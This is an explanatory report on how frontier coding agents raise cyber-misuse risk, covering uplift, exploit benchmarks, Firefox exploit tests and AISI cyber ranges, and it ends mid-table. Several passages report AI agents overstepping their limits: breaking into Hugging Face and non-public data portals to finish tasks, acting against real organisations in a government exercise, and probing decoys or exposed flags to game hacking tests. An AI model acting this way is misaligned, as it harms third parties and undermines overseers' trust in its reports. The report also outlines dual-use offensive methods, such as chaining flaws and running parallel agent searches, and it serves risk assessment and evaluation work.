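# Frontier AI and Misuse: How Gains in Coding and Agentic Work Raise the Risk of Dangerous Uses

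## Coding agents and the meaning of misuse

Misuse of frontier AI is the deliberate use of one of the most capable general-purpose AI models to cause harm. Most of the current concern starts with coding. Developers train and sell these models largely to write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, and people who break into computers do much the same work. They read code, look for mistakes in it, write small programs and try again when something fails. Biology and chemistry raise a similar concern, because a model that helps a student with a laboratory procedure might also help someone make a weapon.

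A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses "frontier AI" in roughly this relative sense. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer is, because newer models are more capable, but it can still do everything it could do then.

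### From completing code to carrying out tasks

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, often short words or pieces of longer ones, and produces them one at a time. The first coding assistants used language models to finish a line that a programmer had begun. The programmer still had to run the program, read the error message and decide what to change.

A coding agent takes over the loop of writing, running and correcting code. Suppose patients complain that their appointments keep vanishing from a dental practice's online booking page. The practice's web developer describes the fault to an agent, which opens the code, drafts a plan, changes a few lines and runs the program. It reads any error that comes back and changes the lines again, until the page works. The model itself can only produce text. A scaffold, the software around the model, turns some of that text into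 commands, runs them and returns the results to the model as new text. The scaffold also stores notes on earlier steps and may coordinate several agents.

Scaffolds can make a large difference to what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared models in a basic scaffold with the same generation of models in the best scaffolds built by outsiders. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gain from the better scaffolds at almost 40 per cent on a standard set of software-repair tasks in late 2024, though the gap has shown signs of narrowing since. A test of a model in a basic scaffold may therefore understate what the same model can do once someone else gives it a better one.

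Developers also charge for this work by the token. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest public model, lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. An agent that read two million tokens and wrote two hundred thousand while fixing the booking page would cost the practice $24. A token budget caps how much work a model may do on a task, so whoever sets the budget, whether a dentist or an attacker, decides how long the agent keeps trying.

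The length of tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of the software tasks in AISI's tests that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40 per cent. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed working independently on projects lasting several days among the things AI could not do. By December 2026 the best public models could do this. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 works on loosely defined engineering problems for days, tests its own work as it goes, and can direct hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The company also says people could misuse the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons.

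### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an intrusion

Suppose the booking page has a second fault that no patient has complained about. Under certain conditions, it shows one patient another patient's records. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is working code, or a working procedure, that takes advantage of the flaw. Here it might be a short program that copies every patient's file. Attackers who found a vulnerability used to need a good deal of skilled labour to develop an exploit for it.

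A flaw in the booking software is called a zero-day if the company that maintains the software doesn't know about it, because the company has had zero days to fix it. No update exists yet, so even a careful practice cannot protect itself by installing one. After the company publishes a fix, anyone can read about the flaw, and each practice remains exposed until it installs the fix.

A hardened target is a system whose defenders have followed good security practice and removed the easy ways in. The term would cover a clinic that installs every update, asks staff for a second proof of identity at login and keeps patient records apart from the public website, but not one that runs five-year-old software and uses a single password for the whole office. Cases in between are less clear. The major American developers belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and several of them treat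 the ability to break into well-defended systems as a warning sign in their safety policies. Yet the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that there is limited agreement on what good security practice is. Meta's policy gives full updates and multi-factor login as an example. OpenAI's policy distinguishes "reasonably hardened" targets from hardened ones, but the wording of its threshold includes no comparable standard. A claim that a model can defeat a hardened target is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose definition it uses.

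A flaw in the booking page is also only one part of a break-in. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into the usual seven steps: reconnaissance (learning about the target), weaponisation (preparing the means of attack), delivery, exploitation, installation of a lasting foothold, command and control from outside, and action on the attacker's objectives, such as stealing or destroying data. An attacker has to get through enough of these steps to reach the goal, and most would-be attackers get stuck somewhere. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to identify the bottlenecks, the steps that stop people who would otherwise continue, and to concentrate safeguards on them. A model adds little risk by helping with a step that anyone can manage, but it adds more if it can go from one step to the next unaided, because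 the attacker then needs neither the skill for each step nor the time to supervise the model.

### Misuse, accident and unauthorised action

The dental practice could lose its records to an agent in more than one way. In the simplest case, a thief tells an agent to break in and copy them. This is misuse because a person wants the harm and uses the model to cause it. Such misuse already happens. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with coding agents doing much of the work.

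A web developer might ask an agent to delete old appointments, and the agent might misread the date format and delete next month's. This is an accident, because nobody wanted that result and the agent made the mistake while doing the task it was given. Bengio and colleagues would class it as a malfunction.

In the remaining case, the receptionist asks an agent for a list of free appointments at other practices in town. One practice does not publish its list, so the agent finds a flaw in that practice's website and takes the list from its database. The receptionist's request was harmless and the agent carried it out competently, but no one had authorised a break-in. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar incident, in which OpenAI models asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took records that were not public.

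An agent's action is unauthorised when it goes beyond the scope that the person in charge meant to grant, even if it breaks no explicit rule. In July 2026, agents in a British government security exercise went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The testers had given them internet access to download tools and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the need for such an instruction had not been clear with models trained to behave well.

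Victims cannot easily tell whether an intrusion by an AI agent was a crime or an accident. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". Whether the intrusion was a crime depended on what people at OpenAI had intended, which Hugging Face could not have learned from the intrusion alone.

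The thief's agent and the receptionist's agent use the same ability to find and exploit a flaw. An intrusion that nobody ordered is therefore good evidence of what a criminal could order, at least from a model with the same safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presents the episode as a sign that models can now carry out complex, multi-step operations, particularly when someone has removed the restrictions on such activity. Accidents are less closely tied to skill. A more capable agent probably makes fewer mistakes with date formats, but people also give it more passwords and leave it alone for longer, so the remaining mistakes can do more damage.

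These cases differ more in their remedies than in the abilities involved. Training a model to refuse a thief's request doesn't help in the receptionist's case, because that request is innocent. Limiting what an agent can access and recording what it does help in every case. Who is making a request, and why, matters mainly for misuse.

### Dual use and uplift

If developers stopped their models from looking for security flaws, the models could not help the dental practice find its own. An ability is dual use when it serves protective or ordinary purposes as well as harmful ones. Searching for vulnerabilities is a clear case, because the web developer and the thief could type the same request, word for word, about the same booking page. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that refuses every question about cybersecurity will hamper defenders.

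The danger a model adds is better measured by uplift than by its ability to find flaws alone. Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with the model than with the other means available. Suppose an experienced hacker could break into a dental practice's computers in an afternoon. An agent that does it in an hour saves the hacker some time. A teenager who would have given up at the first error message gains far more if the same agent, using the same flaw, lets them steal the patient files. The records are stolen in both cases, so the model's contribution can only be judged by comparing what each person did with what they would have managed without it.

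Researchers measure uplift by giving one group a model and another group only the older tools. AISI asked people with no scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because odds differ from probabilities, the change in the success rate depends on the baseline. For example, if 20 in 100 people would have succeeded with the internet alone (an invented figure), multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises that number to about 54. If only 5 would have succeeded, it rises to about 20. The experiment covered only one bottleneck, writing the protocol, and did not measure how many participants could carry it out in a laboratory.

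Researchers differ on what "other means available" includes. Guo and colleagues compare AI with traditional methods of attack, so they count all the help that AI gives as added risk. In defining marginal risk, Bengio and colleagues also subtract the help that existing models already offer. If a free model already finds the flaw in the booking page, a new model that also finds it adds no risk by the second measure but a great deal by the first. The second measure suits a developer deciding whether one release adds risk. But a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could pass that test every time while the total risk rose steeply, so a government that wants to know how much danger AI has brought also needs the comparison with traditional methods.

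Uplift also includes help for experts. Most developers' safety policies concentrate on people with little skill, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these policies generally contain little about expert and well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. A model gives an expert little help in attacking one dental practice, but it could help a great deal in attacking a thousand at once, because the expert's time would otherwise be the limit. The companies have not settled whether to give a thousand slightly more capable novices the same weight as one much more productive expert.

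### From skill to harm

Four links connect a model that writes good software to the theft of a practice's records: general skill, offensive capability, access and harm. Each link offers a chance to interrupt the process, but some chances are better than others.

At the first link, developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model's training or try to remove it afterwards. They can do little of this in cybersecurity, because their customers pay for skill with code. Before release, developers and governments can test whether that skill amounts to offensive capability. Many companies set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers predetermined safeguards.

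Most safeguards work by controlling access. Developers train models to refuse some requests, run classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs), monitor accounts and reserve the fullest capabilities for customers they have vetted. Anthropic, for instance, sends many flagged security questions to less capable models and lets security teams apply for greater access. None of these measures bind someone who has an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, can also give those abilities to a developer with weaker safeguards or none. A company's promises cover only its own models, but a binding rule (a legal duty backed by penalties or by the power to stop a release) can require every developer within a government's jurisdiction to conduct tests, adopt safeguards or do both.

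The last link depends on the dental practice and the company that maintains its booking software. If the company finds the flaw before the thief does and the practice installs the fix, the thief cannot use that flaw, no matter which model they have.

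## How better coding becomes offensive capability

An agent that can repair a website has most of the skills it would need to break into one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it at first gave only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

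If they are right, any company that builds a better coding model also builds a better hacking tool, even if it doesn't intend to. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's training, and "not explicitly" does not rule out plenty of security material in the text and code the model learned from. But outsiders can examine what a break-in requires and compare models that differ in training and general ability.

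### What a break-in shares with ordinary programming

Maintaining software and finding vulnerabilities in it both begin with reading code. A programmer who takes over a medical booking system has to work out how a patient's appointment date travels from the web form through the program and into the database, often across many files that other people wrote. Someone looking for a vulnerability follows the same route and looks for places where the program accepts, without checking, information that a stranger can control. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rate the files in a project from 1 to 5 to decide where to search first. A file that only lists fixed values would get a 1, and one that handles logins might get a 5. Senior programmers make much the same choice when they have limited time to review a colleague's work.

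An agent that guesses at a flaw and tests the guess is debugging. When the web developer's agent suspects that a time-zone error makes appointments vanish, it runs the program with a date that should trigger the error and checks the result. An agent looking for a security flaw also reads the code, guesses where the flaw is, runs the program to test the guess, and starts again if it was wrong.

The test matters because a language model can describe a convincing flaw that does not exist. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that only months earlier AI-written bug reports had a reputation as "unwanted slop", easy to produce and slow to check. Anthropic recommends giving an agent a "task verifier", a tool that checks whether its output has achieved the goal, so that the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Automated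 tests do the same for programmers. For flaws that corrupt a program's memory, standard tools already separate real cases from imagined ones. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and according to Carlini and colleagues every one was real. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Anthropic that the later Mythos 5.1 was especially strong at tasks with abundant objective feedback. Hacking provides a lot of this feedback, because a model can check whether its attack crashed the program.

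An attacker who can only crash the booking page still can't steal the patients' records. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that demonstrating a bug shows only that someone can reach it, which is far from causing harm with it. To get further, the attacker has to write a program that puts the booking software into a precise state its makers never planned for. This takes detailed knowledge of how a computer stores data and carries out instructions, which programmers also use to speed up slow software or fit it into a small device.

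Modern software also has several layers of protection, so one flaw often isn't enough for an attack. One flaw might reveal some information and another might allow a small change, and neither looks serious alone. Joining them resembles what programmers call integration, which means fitting together parts that different people wrote so that each produces what the next one expects. Mythos Preview joined four flaws in a single browser exploit and got past the isolation of both the browser and the operating system. Cheng and colleagues write that this ability to assemble complete attacks concerned Anthropic most in its internal testing. The same ability makes it harder for maintainers to set priorities, because a flaw they have rated as minor may be what an attacker needs to complete a serious attack.

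A hacker, like any programmer, has to read error messages, try something else when a step fails, and eventually abandon an approach that isn't working. Models still fell short at this in late 2025, so long chains of steps remained an effective barrier. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an assessment by Irregular, a company that tests models on hacking, describes systems that usually produced the right next command but struggled to keep to a plan over thousands of interactions, remember what they had learned about a network, and back out of dead ends.

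### How small gains compound

Part of the barrier is that the risk of failure adds up over many steps. Suppose a break-in takes 32 steps and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all 32 right is 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose the agent notices each failure and tries once more, with the same 90 per cent chance. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). The chance of finishing rises to 0.99 to the power of 32, or about 72 per cent, even though the agent is no better at getting a step right the first time.

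One retry with a 90 per cent chance of success means recovering from nine failures in ten. The table shows the results for other recovery rates, all for a task of 32 steps with a 90 per cent chance of success on the first attempt at each step.

| Failures the agent recovers from | Success at each step | Success over all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3% |
| A quarter | 92.5% | 8% |
| Half | 95% | 19% |
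| Three quarters | 97.5% | 44% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 72% |

If the agent recovered from nine in ten of its failures instead of half, its success rate on single steps would rise only from 95 to 99 per cent, but its rate of completed break-ins would rise from 19 to 72 per cent. Steady progress in error recovery can therefore look like a sudden jump, and someone who tracks only completed attacks may get little warning.

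Some evaluations show models improving at attacks that require several steps. On Irregular's hardest tasks, which require joining several vulnerabilities, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent by late autumn. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* records continued improvement on self-contained challenges but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. Neither result proves that better recovery from errors was the cause. Irregular credits a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds.

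The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. If an agent is wrong about how the booking software stores passwords, its second attempt will probably repeat the error. In the extreme case, the retry adds nothing and the chance of finishing stays at 3 per cent. Anthropic still saw this weakness when its staff used Mythos 5.1 for research in 2026, and lists "repeatedly trying actions that are not working" among the model's strategic mistakes.

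Dependence between steps can also help an attacker. Suppose all 32 steps depend on one insight into the network. If the agent has that insight nine times in ten and then gets every step right, it finishes 90 per cent of the time without any retries. The 3 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable forecast for an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of individual steps.

A failed exploit against a real target can crash the program or alert the people who run it. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers value stable exploits because they may have only one chance to use them. In AISI's simulated networks, the software records suspicious activity but nobody acts on it, so retrying is easier there than it would be against a company with a security team on duty.

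### Two exploits against 181

The best-known evidence of a jump comes from Firefox, where Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities within two weeks in early 2026. Anthropic then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to write exploits for them. An exploit counted as a success only if it could read and write a file on the target system, as an attacker would. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and warned that the gap was unlikely to last very long.

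About a month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further attempts.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, explains how the test worked. Researchers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and gave the model five attempts starting from each. The model had to survey the crashes, judge which could lead to control of the program, and develop one into an exploit. It scored nothing for no progress, half a point for partial control and a full point for running code of its own choosing. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for Opus 4.6.

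The test imitated only the component of Firefox that runs code from web pages. It left out defences such as the sandbox, a barrier that normally keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox. An attacker could not have used these exploits as they stood against someone browsing the web.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful exploits relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the rate of complete exploits fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent. Across the versions with and without them, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a gain in reliability than of a gain in the range of bugs the model can exploit. Describing the result as "ninety times as many exploits"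 would be misleading, though reliability still matters a lot because an attacker may need only one good flaw.

Anthropic has since run the same test on newer models. The scores for partial control help to show where the improvement happened.

| Model | At least partial control | Complete exploit | Share of partial successes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
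| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

Opus 4.8 got part of the way in most attempts but seldom finished. Opus 5 got part of the way only somewhat more often but finished six times as often. From Opus 4.8 onwards, the models improved mostly at completing attacks, as one would expect if small gains compound over a chain of steps. Mythos 5.1 completed 245 of the 250 attempts, so the test is no longer hard enough to distinguish the strongest models.

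### Does general ability explain it?

Opus 5 offers a cleaner test of the claim about training than Mythos Preview does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that the company avoided training it directly on offensive cyber tasks. It still wrote 131 complete Firefox exploits, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, this is strong evidence that a company can leave offensive work out of training and still end up with a model that writes browser exploits.

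Models with about the same general ability can, however, differ greatly at writing exploits. On an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks, Opus 5 scores 160.7 and Mythos 5 scores 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Mythos 5 wrote 221 exploits and Opus 5 wrote 131. The gap may come from the models' size, their training data or something else the index doesn't capture. Developers may therefore have some influence over how much exploit skill comes with a given level of coding skill, though Opus 5's 131 exploits suggest that they cannot keep it close to zero.

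General ability also rose unusually fast with Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes this as a one-time event that raised the whole trend without making later progress faster. Some of the jump in exploits was therefore probably a real jump in the underlying skills, and compounding then made it look larger.

### Agents that build and direct other agents

Even a reliable agent is slow if it has to search a large program alone. Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of Mythos Preview at once and gave each a different file, so that they would not all report the same bug. Another copy then checked the reports and set aside flaws too minor to matter. In one search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found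 this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Running many copies of a model helps because a search for flaws needs only one success. Suppose each run has one chance in 500 (an invented figure) of finding a serious flaw. A single run will almost certainly fail, but a thousand independent runs have about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. Copies of the same model are not fully independent, since they tend to miss the same flaws, and giving them different files only partly solves this. A copy that checks another's work may also make the same mistake.

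Dividing up the work of an attack, building the tools and combining the results once took a team. In late 2025, Irregular found that people still supplied the goals, the coordination and much of the error correction. It thought the main obstacles to automating more of an intrusion lay in how models connected to tools and workflows. But the scaffold that makes those connections is an ordinary program, as is a tool that tests a guess a thousand times, and a model that writes good software can write both. Mythos Preview added its own diagnostic code to programs as it searched them for vulnerabilities, and current models can direct large teams of agents. Better coding therefore helps an attacker both carry out the attack and build the software that runs it.

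The change matters most for people without a team. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. Anthropic built the model, and the engineers had its computers and their colleagues to help them, so their experience is only a rough guide to what an outsider could do. But it does show that the person giving the instructions does not need to understand the exploit.

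Coordinating an operation has remained harder for models than writing individual exploits. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage operation, including planning it and recovering from errors, on a simulated network with monitoring and simulated staff. On nine of its scenarios, Opus 5 succeeded in 33.7 per cent of attempts and Mythos 5 in 47.0 per cent. By mid-2026, a model that wrote a working exploit in almost nine out of ten Firefox trials still failed in most of its attempts to run a whole operation.

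### Was the jump overstated?

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, acknowledges that models that get better at coding also get better at exploiting bugs. But it says that announcing a dangerous model and withholding it has "elements of a publicity stunt". Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

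Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tries to answer the question in its title *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) with public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Seven months is a large lead, but a model on the old trend would have reached the same level around November 2026.

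Epoch AI also explains why the two models had seemed equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Models were also already scoring near the maximum on several tests, which left little room for a better model to stand out. The index isn't fully independent of the companies, since many of its scores come from their own publications. But it includes tests by AISI and academic researchers, and newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench support the same conclusion.

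The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. After Mythos Preview appeared, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But spending also surged in those months, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use to search their software. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only limited evidence that the skill was not new.

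The strongest counter-evidence comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for vulnerabilities in it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did notably better than the earlier tools. But few projects receive so much scrutiny. The dental practice's booking software, which perhaps nobody has ever audited, would have many more vulnerabilities left to find, though an older model might find many of them too.

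Epoch AI concludes that models have clearly become much better at exploiting flaws, but that their progress at finding flaws on a fixed budget remains uncertain. It sees the improvement in discovery mainly as fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Skill at exploitation reduces false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. In a sample of 198 reports from Mythos Preview, experts hired by Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89 per cent of the time. Both defenders and attackers can therefore spend less time sorting through reports.

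Later results support the distinction between finding and exploiting flaws. In another Anthropic test, models look for flaws at about 830 points in open-source programs and try to exploit what they find. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 found something at nearly the same share of points (79.4, 80.0 and 78.7 per cent), but took full control of the program at 4, 13 and 17 points respectively. All of the points had inputs already known to cause crashes, so the test may be too easy to reveal differences in discovery. Discovery may also still be improving. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a further gain in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists better coding and reasoning among the improvements in the same model.

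## How offensive cyber capability is measured

Evaluators test hacking ability on single flaws, imitations of whole networks and real products. In a single-flaw test, a model might get a copy of a dental practice's booking page with one flaw. In a network test, it might start at the reception computer and try to reach the patient database. In a product test, it would get the current commercial version of the booking software, which has no known flaws. More realistic tests take longer to build, and their results are harder to compare.

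### Short tasks and time horizons

Most short tests use capture the flag, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, where an outsider should not be able to read it, and the model passes if it returns that text. AISI grades its tasks at four levels of difficulty, from one suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to one for experts. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

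A time horizon is a finer measure than a four-level scale. It is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute first gives every task a duration, timing human experts on more than a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the models on all of the tasks, relates success to duration, and finds the duration at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

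Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of the tasks that take an expert five minutes, 80 per cent of those that take 16 minutes and 40 per cent of those that take two hours. Its time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is 16 minutes. AISI estimated the same horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

The 95 and 40 per cent figures illustrate the method and are not test results. The 16 minutes describe how hard the task is for a person, and the model may need more or less time. The measure is rough because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily finish others that people find hard.

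AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason through a problem before answering. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, which is over three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one. The February estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

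METR's tests of software engineering give a similar result. AISI uses METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This fits the view that hacking skill comes with coding skill, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained in different ways, because two separate skills could also grow at the same pace if companies invested heavily in both.

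Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI's tasks were too short to measure by how much. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit on tokens. When a model hardly ever fails, the task length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time is longer than any task in the test, so any estimate of it from the fitted curve is a guess.

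AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests, not much more than the agent used to repair the booking page for $24 in the earlier example. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore measure what a model can do with a small token budget and a simple scaffold, while a determined attacker would use more tokens and a better scaffold.

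### When a flag is not a break-in

A model can also return the right flag without breaking into anything. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, reconstructed 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four widely used benchmarks. They found a demonstrated exploit for only 62 to 87 per cent of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Other flags were exposed in the test environment, and the models recalled a few from their training data. Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 per cent and changed the models' ranking.

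Some of those other solutions were legitimate. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and reviewers concluded that the model had calculated it in 115 of them. Language models did most of the judging, but security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with the large majority of verdicts. The study did not include AISI's own tasks, so its results can't show how much to lower AISI's figures. They do show that evaluators need to check how a model got its answer.

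Models sometimes look for the answer outside the test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking *ExploitGym*, a hacking test with 898 tasks that start from real vulnerabilities and require working exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later experiment with decoys around the hardest of these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. An evaluator who looked only at the final score might have credited the older model with exploits it had not written.

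### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Short tasks leave out most of what an intruder does after the first success, such as learning the network's layout and moving from one machine to the next. A cyber range tests these steps too, by giving the model a simulated network on which it can attempt a whole operation. AISI's first two ranges were small and had no active defenders. Their builders had made sure that a successful attack route existed, and the attacker started with a foothold inside the network.

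In The Last Ones, the attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected database on a company network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the results, groups the steps into nine milestones. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but its target is an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

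Counting the steps a model completes gives some warning before any model completes a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached step 22, which is more than two thirds of the steps but about six of the 14 hours of work, because the later steps take longer. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than one and a half steps, and none got past the third step.

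Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI then tested a newer version, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between six successes and three could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview matters more to anyone who relies on pre-release tests, because a developer can improve a model considerably without changing its name.

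Larger token budgets also helped. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress. If Opus 4.6 had gained the full 59 per cent, it would have gone from 9.8 steps to about 16, or half of the attack. Another gain of the same size would have taken a billion tokens. An attacker can therefore make more progress with a larger budget, but over this period waiting for a better model helped more.

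### Zero Energy

By December 2026 AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer systems, helped review the security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find its own way through such a network, with "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

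The fictional company keeps its corporate, management and research accounts in separate systems. Its administrators use a dedicated workstation, its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and its computers run software that looks for attacks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no account on it. They were told only their objective, which was to take administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a protected form of the chief administrator's password.

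AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's newer models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed one run fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
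|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
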